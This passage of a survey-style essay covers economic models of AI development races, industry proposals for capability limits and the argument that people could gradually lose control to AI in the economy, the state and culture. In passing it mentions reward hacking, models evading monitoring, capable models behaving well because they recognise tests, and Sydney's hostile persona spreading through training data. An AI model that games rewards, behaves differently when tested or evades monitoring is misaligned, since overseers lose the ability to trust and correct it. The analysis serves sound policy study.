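The penalty has an upper limit because the regulator makes mistakes. If it judged wrongly one time in twenty, helpful systems would beat the pretenders even at the maximum penalty. But if pretending used only 11 per cent of a system's resources, no penalty would let helpful systems win at the original error rate. A regulator that is bad at telling the two apart therefore can't compensate with harsher penalties.

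Rules can also be too strict for developers. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models rival developers and finds that penalising every risky shortcut lowers welfare when the risk of disaster is small. If shortcuts make development 1.5 times as fast, this happens whenever the risk is below about 33 per cent. The threshold is so high because the model counts only the developers' own losses in a disaster.

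Too much governance may also reduce people's freedom. In *The Narrow Corridor*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between a capable state and a society able to restrain it. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to score countries on the strength of the state and of society. The model scored China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as dominated by the state, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as weak on both measures. It may well have learned the theory from the book, so the scores illustrate the theory better than they test it. In Chakraborty's simulation, by contrast, governance has no interests of its own and could never become a tyranny.

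### What a version with competing actors would need

A version with competing actors would first have to give each company and AI system its own objective. This matters because, as Lo and Zhao show, when helpful AI systems make people richer and people then support all AI systems equally, the helpful ones are at a disadvantage, since their rivals share the reward without helping. Helpfulness spreads only if people favor helpful systems, for example by repairing them first after a failure. But checking which systems are helpful takes effort, and everyone can benefit from other people's checks. If those who check gain nothing extra, checking dies out, and then helpfulness does too.

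The simulation would also have to let the partners' need for each other change. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives people and AI separate payoffs and examines when a deal leaves people at least as well off as before AI. An AI that does not care about people, and has nothing to fear from them, will give up no more than their cooperation adds to its output. Suppose people need 20 per cent of all resources to be as well off as before. A deal that gives them this share is possible if the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without them, but not if it would lose only 10 per cent.

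The simulation would need to represent people as separate groups, because the AI may depend on some of them and not on others. Mohseni finds that if several identical groups can supply the same input, competition drives each group's share down to what it would get without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, can do well while everyone else falls behind, and Chakraborty's average would hide this difference.

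Governance would have to result from somebody's choices. Chakraborty suggests letting public institutions, firms and civil groups jointly determine its strength. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) takes a step in this direction with a game between regulators, AI firms and users. The firms choose whether to generate true or false information, and the regulators choose whether to regulate.

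## A race between developers that can trade safety for speed

Chakraborty's simulation leaves out competition between developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where any team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and economists were still citing it in late 2026.

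### How the race works

In this model, *n* teams race to build the first AI, with no regulator. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

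A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The value of μ sets how much ability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, while ability can add up to 10. If μ is 0.1, the least able team can beat the most able one by skipping precautions.

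Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium in three cases. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing increases its payoff from *s*(1 − *e*) to *s*, a gain of *se*. But lower safety also reduces its payoff by ε if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

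If each team knows only its own capability *x*, similar reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Weaker teams take fewer precautions, but the strongest team still wins. Its capability averages *n*μ/(*n* + 1), so the risk is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) when μ is below *en* − *e* + 1.

If all capabilities are public, the strongest team can base its safety level on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. This is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the runner-up's payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 0.2 if enmity is 1 and 0.4 if enmity is 0.5. The average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), so the risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is at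 most *e*. For larger μ, some leads are big enough for total safety, and we add the term (μ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ<sup>*n*</sup>) to the formula.

With μ = 1, the probability of disaster is:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
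| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

### Fewer rivals or friendlier rivals

With four hostile teams and no information, halving the number of teams and halving enmity both cut the risk from 0.75 to 0.50. With private information, the risk is 0.67 with half the teams and 0.68 with half the enmity. With public information, halving enmity does better, at 0.61 against 0.67. Going from five hostile teams to two lowers the risk more than halving enmity does, whatever the teams know, but that comparison is less fair because removing three of five teams is a bigger change.

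Adding teams can also lower the risk. When ability matters a great deal and stays private, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses their model to study another method, in which firms promise in advance to share extraordinary profits. Two hostile teams with no information can each expect a payoff of 0.25, although both would get 0.5 if they took full precautions. If a promise to share profits halved their enmity, they would choose full precautions, and each could expect 0.75. The promise would be hard to enforce if courts were weak, because the winner would by then be more powerful than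 everyone else.

### Why information can raise the risk

The table's most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about how capable any team is. A team that knows it is weak would rarely win with full precautions, so it has little to lose by being reckless. A strong team knows this and takes fewer precautions in response. When enmity is 1, the strongest possible team is only as careful as an uninformed team, and every other team is less careful.

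Public information lets a leader that is far ahead be careful, but it pushes a leader with a close rival to take fewer safety precautions. At μ = 1 and full enmity, these effects cancel exactly, so the risk is the same as with private information. With two teams and μ = 2, the risk is higher with public information (0.42) than with private information (0.33). Armstrong and colleagues describe this as an information hazard, a case in which spreading true information causes harm.

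The comparison between public and private information depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) allow for luck by adding a "decisiveness" setting, which determines how reliably a small lead brings victory. In their simulation, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. In less decisive races, teams stop cutting corners on safety if they can see a wide gap between them, but continue if they cannot see it. Having no information is still at least as safe as either.

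Emery and colleagues assume that the loser's AI can also cause harm. Each team then has less reason to give up speed for safety, because part of the outcome depends on its rival. With two hostile, uninformed teams and μ = 1, the risk rises from 0.50 to 0.625 if a quarter of overall safety depends on the loser.

### Races without a finishing line

Real developers can also watch each other and change course, but in the original model each team chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

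Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the top speed of development. The disaster rate is assumed to be constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If that rate is below 0.5 per unit of time, lasting restraint is impossible. If it is between 0.5 and 1, the firms may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is above 1, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. When safety advances at nine tenths of top speed, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

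In this setting, the danger often comes from secrecy. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival responds, so restraint may break down when the delay is long. Openness lets each firm check that the other has slowed down. The original model cannot capture this benefit because its teams cannot respond to what they see.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces the catastrophe whether or not it moves first, so the danger does not affect its decision. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid the danger because a pause by one may lead the other to pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another two-country model, restraint depends on how uncertain victory is. A country that races lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85. If victory is fairly predictable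 (an uncertainty setting of 0.15), racing against an equal rival that has paused raises its chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent. With ten times the uncertainty, the chance rises only to 52 per cent, which may not be worth the extra danger.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. A catastrophe at one laboratory ruins all of them, and arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan sets the risk for three racing laboratories at 75 per cent, a figure from a published scenario, and then calculates how other arrangements would change it:

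| | Months to reach AI better than top experts | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Two laboratories racing** | 28 | 53% |
| **Three laboratories racing** | 18 | 75% |
| **Four or five laboratories racing** | 15 | 81% |
| **Three laboratories under a common speed rule** | 69 | 6% |

If only one of the three developers adopts the slow pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk is 57 per cent. When Gan starts from a risk of 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. That is still a large reduction, but the absolute numbers depend on the chosen scenario and are not forecasts.

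Extra competitors do harm in quite different models. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. Emery and colleagues confirm that enmity raises risk. The claim that information raises risk is much less certain, because the effect weakens when luck matters and can reverse when rivals respond to each other.

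Experiments with people partly support the idea that weaker competitors take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind led people to make unsafe choices, but the data did not show the predicted difference between risk levels. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in the same game and found that they followed more extreme policies than people. An unsafe move earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for a safe move. Unsafe choices also built up a risk borne only by the player who made them, so the game is a poor test of Fudenberg and Koh's prediction about a disaster that both sides share.

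### Faster research at Anthropic

These models assume that what a developer loses by delaying is fixed or follows a set path, but evidence from late 2026 suggests that the loss is growing. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80 per cent of the speed-up coming from AI's help with research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

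When research moves twice as fast, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay did before. In the race model, this is like doubling the amount that safety takes off a team's score, which becomes *c* − 2*s*. With μ = 1, full enmity and no information, the risk rises from 0.50 to 0.75 for two teams and from 0.80 to 0.90 for five. But if faster research also doubles the differences in ability between teams, the two effects cancel out. METR studied only one company, so its report cannot show whether those differences are growing too.

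Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. Publishing them would create a different information hazard from the one in the race model, because rivals would learn how to improve, not just who is ahead. If this narrowed the leader's lead from 0.4 to 0.2 in a hostile race with public capabilities, the risk would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

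Sharing methods could also slow a race if every developer did it. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every finding immediately slow to the same pace as they would under the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. Gan notes that in practice laboratories publish late and incompletely, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### Common limits on capability

On 30 November, two developers proposed ways to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone training its next flagship model by at least six weeks and called for federal law to bind every developer, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with developers having to show that their safeguards were good enough before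 passing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

In the race model, such a limit resembles a minimum safety level. Five hostile teams with no information and μ = 1 would normally choose a safety level of 0.2. If all of them must choose at least 0.7, the risk falls from 80 to 30 per cent and each still has a one-in-five chance of winning. But a team that could cheat would do best by dropping to about 0.45. This would raise its chance of winning to 45 per cent, its expected payoff from 0.14 to 0.20, and the overall risk to 41 per cent. The limit therefore needs someone, such as a regulator or outside assessors, to detect and punish cheating.

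It also needs a good measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other measurements. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* quotes his proposal that developers should not cross common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though he acknowledged that they would show competitors where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the original race model, that disclosure could make a close race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it would make restraint easier to check.

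Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity, leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored only 137. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

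Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can lead a model to raise its score in unintended ways. Armstrong and colleagues recommended steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks, and a limit on the wrong measure could steer it away from them. Kaplan would add direct tests of capability and of a model's ability to evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, and have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. These additions would make the limit harder to get around, but each would give a regulator more to check.

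### When safety helps a developer to win

In the race described so far, safety always slows a developer down, but it can also help a developer compete. Customers may prefer a model that does not leak their data or delete their files. If such advantages make up for half of the speed lost to safety, a team's score becomes *c* − 0.5*s*. With full enmity, no information and μ = 1, the risk then falls from 0.50 to zero for two teams, and from 0.80 to 0.60 for five. If the advantages make up for all of the lost speed, every team chooses full safety.

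Some evidence suggests that capability and safety can improve together. IT之家 lists automated misalignment scores for four recent Claude models, which fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that more capable models are also better at recognising tests, so they may behave well partly because they detect the test.

Investors' reaction is harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent the morning its delay became news, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. It also points out that outsiders cannot check whether the delay happened, and that Anthropic warned in its own prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

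Caution could also benefit a firm if it persuades rivals to slow down. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to moving carefully causes its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan finds a weaker effect, and rivals may speed up slightly if the prize is small compared with what every laboratory stands to keep. Both results depend on rivals believing the commitment, which is difficult when only the company can see its own training schedule.

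Developers are also likely to earn the least from safety measures that prevent the worst harms. A bank that chooses a more reliable model gets most of the benefit itself, through fewer errors and leaks. If it pays more to a developer that is less likely to cause a worldwide disaster, it shares the benefit with everyone, including its competitors, and still faces the risk from every other developer.

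## Gradual replacement of people in the economy, the state and culture

In the race models, developers risk a sudden disaster. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control more slowly, without an accident, an attack or an AI system that seeks power. This could happen even if every system did exactly what the company or ministry using it wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with the influence people have over companies and governments. People exert it deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because these institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has lived without it.

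AI could end institutions' need for people, and institutions that held back from replacing people would be outcompeted by those that didn't. People could ask one institution to protect them from another, for example by asking the state to restrain companies, but the state would be replacing people too. If this went on for long enough, people would no longer be able to reverse it.

People could lose control to AI without anyone ever deciding to give it up, and the early stages would look like success. 80,000 Hours gives the example of politicians who use AI advisers to win elections and keep voters happy. Later, a company's board might overrule its AI and see its share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy.

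### Selection between firms

In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), the head of a hammer company wants to keep workers whose families he has known for years. But a competitor switches to robots and AI agents, and most customers want the cheapest hammer. His company must either switch too or close, and the workers lose their jobs either way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that human-AI teams could outcompete people working alone before AI does so by itself, so people who use AI may benefit first.

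How long this takes depends on how large the advantage is. Suppose AI-run firms start with 1 per cent of a market, and the ratio of their sales to those of human-run firms grows by 10 per cent a year. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so AI-run firms reach half the market when 1.1<sup>*t*</sup> = 99, which takes about 48 years. If the ratio grows by 50 per cent a year, it takes about 11 years. The shift is easy to miss in its early years. At the slower rate, AI-run firms have only 9 per cent of the market after 24 years, and 91 per cent after 72.

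A government could narrow the gap by taxing AI-run firms or making them employ human supervisors. Suppose such a rule takes 5 or 10 percentage points off the yearly growth in the ratio. The time until AI-run firms hold half the market is then:

| Growth without the rule | No rule | 5 points less | 10 points less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% a year** | 48 years | 94 years | Never |
| **50% a year** | 11 years | 12 years | 14 years |

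A rule that stops AI from replacing people when its advantage over them is small barely slows replacement when the advantage is large, so a government would have to keep tightening the rule as AI improved.

Suppose that only one of two equally large countries removes the whole 10 per cent advantage, and that output from human-run firms stays constant in both. The other country's economy is about twice as large after 48 years and more than ten times as large after 72, when AI-run firms produce 83 per cent of the two countries' combined output. People in the first country are no poorer than before, but the other country can spend far more on its army and on foreign land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up in the states whose people have the least influence. Trade would add to the pressure on the first country, because its customers could buy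 cheaper goods from AI-run firms abroad unless its government taxed those too.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and pay for work has made up about 60 per cent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to describe a loop in which people earn money by producing what other people want. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer earns wages too. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what former workers want.

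Earlier machines also took over jobs, but people moved to tasks that the machines couldn't do. Calculators did the arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate. AI may learn to do both. Rising wages would not show that workers are safe. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last.

Relative disempowerment in the economy could be comfortable. People would live on dividends or public payments while a growing share of output went into computing centres whose purposes meant nothing to them. Higher prices or shortages of necessities could lead to absolute disempowerment. A fertiliser plant might close, for example, because a data centre outbid it for gas. Because AI would produce entertainment at almost no cost, it could stay cheap even when people had too little food.

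### The state

States depend on people for money, force and the daily work of applying the law. If AI-run companies paid most of the taxes, a government would gain little by educating its citizens, a problem that some oil states already have. Automated forces would not refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrew the government, and with good enough surveillance, a government could stop a protest before it began. Officials also soften bad rules by using their judgement when they apply the law.

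Rivalry can push states to adopt AI, much as competition pushes firms. CBS News points out that if the United States lets AI make decisions in battle, its enemies will face pressure to do the same. Rulers may also find AI attractive at home, because AI officials that they can control don't take bribes or build rival factions.

A state that had replaced most of its staff with AI might appear to work very well, with less crime and better services, and elections could continue. But politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant, and an oversight board might need another AI system to understand what it was overseeing. Citizens would then be relatively disempowered. Their disempowerment would become absolute if the state pursued its own survival and treated human decisions as errors or security risks. Someone could then lose a home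 or a licence under a rule no person understood, with no official to appeal to.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution, in which beliefs, stories and customs spread when people pass them on. This dependence on people has limited how harmful an idea can become. For instance, a religion that forbids its members to have children survives only as long as it wins converts. If AI systems could also create ideas and pass them on, an ideology might keep spreading no matter how badly it harmed its followers.

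In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight, but the behaviour spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

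*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) distinguishes three ways AI could displace people in culture. It could make songs and articles, choose which ones reach people, and replace the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe. Sahoo considers culture more dangerous than the economy or the state because people notice when they can't find work, but may not notice when their own wishes change. This also makes the claim hard to test, because people could be content in either a healthy culture or a captured one. Researchers can at least measure how much popular content people still make and choose.

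Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America. Many Indigenous artists produce remarkable work, and digital media spread it more widely than before, yet their cultures have little influence in the states around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-made content would override people's judgement and direct their energy to purposes that do not benefit them.

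### How pressure spreads between systems

People normally expect these systems to check one another, as when a state regulates an industry, but influence between them can also do harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies likewise have reason to oppose rules that would reduce their profits, and each success leaves them more money for the next campaign.

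Lobbying of this kind would speed up the growth of AI-run firms in the market example. If their yearly advantage starts at about 10 per cent and rises by 1 percentage point for every 3 percentage points of market share they hold, they reach half the market after about 36 years instead of 48.

Attempts to protect people in one area can also create problems in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, former workers can meet their basic needs, but they depend on a state that has less need of them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, predicts that many citizens would feel forced to become full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead. They might also have to compete for resources with digital beings that seemed more deserving.

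### Resistance and countries at different speeds

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that people would watch their influence disappear without organising. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. AI now threatens the jobs of many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

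Resistance could stop the process in the market example. Suppose strikes, boycotts and new laws reduce the 10 per cent advantage by 1 percentage point for every 3 points of the market that AI-run firms hold. Their share then levels off at 30 per cent.

People may act before they have lost anything. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their savings and so cause it to fail. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which expectations about very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology exists. The expectations need not be accurate. The public may demand limits on AI because it blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused.

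He also argues that countries will change at different paces. The European Union's worker protections could soften job losses, and China's Communist Party could control adoption directly, whereas the United States leaves more to companies. Within a country, people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost work to it could form separate political blocs. Open conflict between them could restrain AI, entrench it or take society in a direction neither side intended.

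Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and protest, so the criticism is partly unfair. They argue that both become less effective as people lose leverage. Resistance would therefore have a much better chance when AI-run firms held 10 per cent of the market than when they held 90. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Slower countries could learn from the mistakes of faster ones, but they might lose power in the meantime, as in the two-country example. His case against a smooth and inevitable decline is strong, but it gives little reason to expect people to win the conflicts he foresees.

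### Whether everyone would lose power

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that human wages would disappear but disputes that all people would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, including the AI-run firms, and well-aligned AI could invest it for them. The leaders of AI companies and powerful states would also be few enough to agree on limits to competition, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group. He guesses that if developers solve technical alignment, universal disempowerment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

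A family without capital loses its leverage in both cases. The cases differ in whether anyone could still reverse the process, and legal ownership doesn't guarantee that. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King neither sets taxes nor decides how to spend them. Shareholders who were afraid to overrule their company's AI could end up in a similar position. But the history of the monarchy also supports Jedlička, because English kings did not lose their powers unnoticed, and Parliament fought a civil war over them.

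Davidson adds that a gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. This is a good argument about people who still have leverage when the danger becomes clear, but most workers may have lost theirs by then.

### How fast societies adopt AI

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by AI's capabilities. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

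In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue from history that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products each have their own speed limit. They expect the largest effects to take decades. They also expect people to remain in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI.

The market example also gives a timescale of decades for a 10 per cent advantage, so slow adoption does not by itself refute Kulveit and colleagues. Selection can also favour new organisations over slow ones. An established insurer may need ten years to reorganise its work around AI, while a new insurer could organise its work that way from the start. The new insurer would still need a licence and customers who trusted it, so institutions could slow it down too. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether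 institutions will adapt before people lose the leverage to make them adapt. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, but also to remove some bottlenecks, for example by speeding up drug testing. That could save lives but would leave less time to adapt.

Surveys suggest most workplaces have changed slowly. The Indian Express's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reports that 38 per cent of employees told Gallup in late 2025 that their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same as in the previous quarter. In another survey, 80 per cent of firms saw no effect on their productivity or employment. A PwC survey in Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* (2026) found that 14 per cent of workers used generative AI daily and 6 per cent used agents. Software development has changed much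 faster than the average workplace.

Hiring has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI, those whose tasks AI could do. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports on an indicator from the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. In France, each extra 10 percentage points of exposure was associated with 12.4 per cent lower growth in vacancies between the launch of ChatGPT and the third quarter of 2026. The figure was 10.8 per cent in Germany and 10.2 per cent in Sweden. In France, the slowdown affected experienced workers about as much as beginners, and there was no significant link between exposure and vacancy growth before ChatGPT.

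Studies of employment disagree more. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, mostly where AI automates work rather than assisting with it. Vibration's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports a more recent Stanford figure of 19 per cent, with the fall due mainly to firms hiring fewer people. In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell by 14 per cent from late 2022, according to ifo Institute figures reported in Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). But total employment grew by 1.8 per cent in the most exposed German occupations and fell by 6.4 per cent in the least exposed.

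Other evidence shows no special harm to the young. Infobae also reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, found similar hiring slowdowns among younger and older workers in occupations that use AI heavily. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in US graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

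These results fit a slow start to replacement, since a firm can shrink its staff by not replacing people who leave. They also fit a slowdown after the post-pandemic hiring boom, and none of the studies proves that AI was the cause. So far they support Kapoor and colleagues on the speed of replacement. They are weak evidence about the long-term direction, because employment can stay high for years before people lose their leverage. A lasting fall in labour's 60 per cent share of US output would be stronger evidence for Kulveit and colleagues.

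### Remedies and the need for coordination

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They would start by measuring it, for example through AI's share of output, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. A country can do this alone at little cost, but poorly designed measures could miss a slow decline. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence on culture, with a compulsory review if any component falls by more than a set amount within 12 months. If that amount were 5 percentage points, a component could fall by 4 points a year for a decade, losing 40 points in total, without triggering a review. Sahoo also proposes fixed warning levels, which would be better suited to detecting a gradual decline.

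Kulveit and colleagues suggest direct limits such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. The last of these conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights. All such limits give up some of AI's benefits, so firms have reason to evade them and countries not to adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think the limits depend on international coordination and would mostly buy time.

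*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. It urges governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But the revenue would make governments less dependent on their citizens' work, so voters would also need a secure say in how governments spent it.

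Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that companies should build "strategic friction" into their work by requiring a person to act at set points. This would preserve skills that people lose when they only approve what AI does. A hospital or a public agency could adopt this practice on its own, but a firm in a price war would need its competitors to do the same.

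Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to set binding standards for AI in culture, and an international body to help countries recognise one another's standards. Companies that met the standards could then sell to a larger market, so joining would bring a commercial benefit as well as a cost. Because AI products change much faster than the assemblies' 18-month cycles, Sahoo would require companies to get approval before releasing new kinds of cultural AI.

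Measures that make people more effective need less coordination, because a country can adopt them without falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. A tenant could use such a delegate to contest an eviction that a landlord's AI had prepared. This would help only if the delegate were about as capable as the landlord's AI, and if a court still had some reason to listen to tenants.

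## Handing decisions to AI: a voting model and evidence from real use

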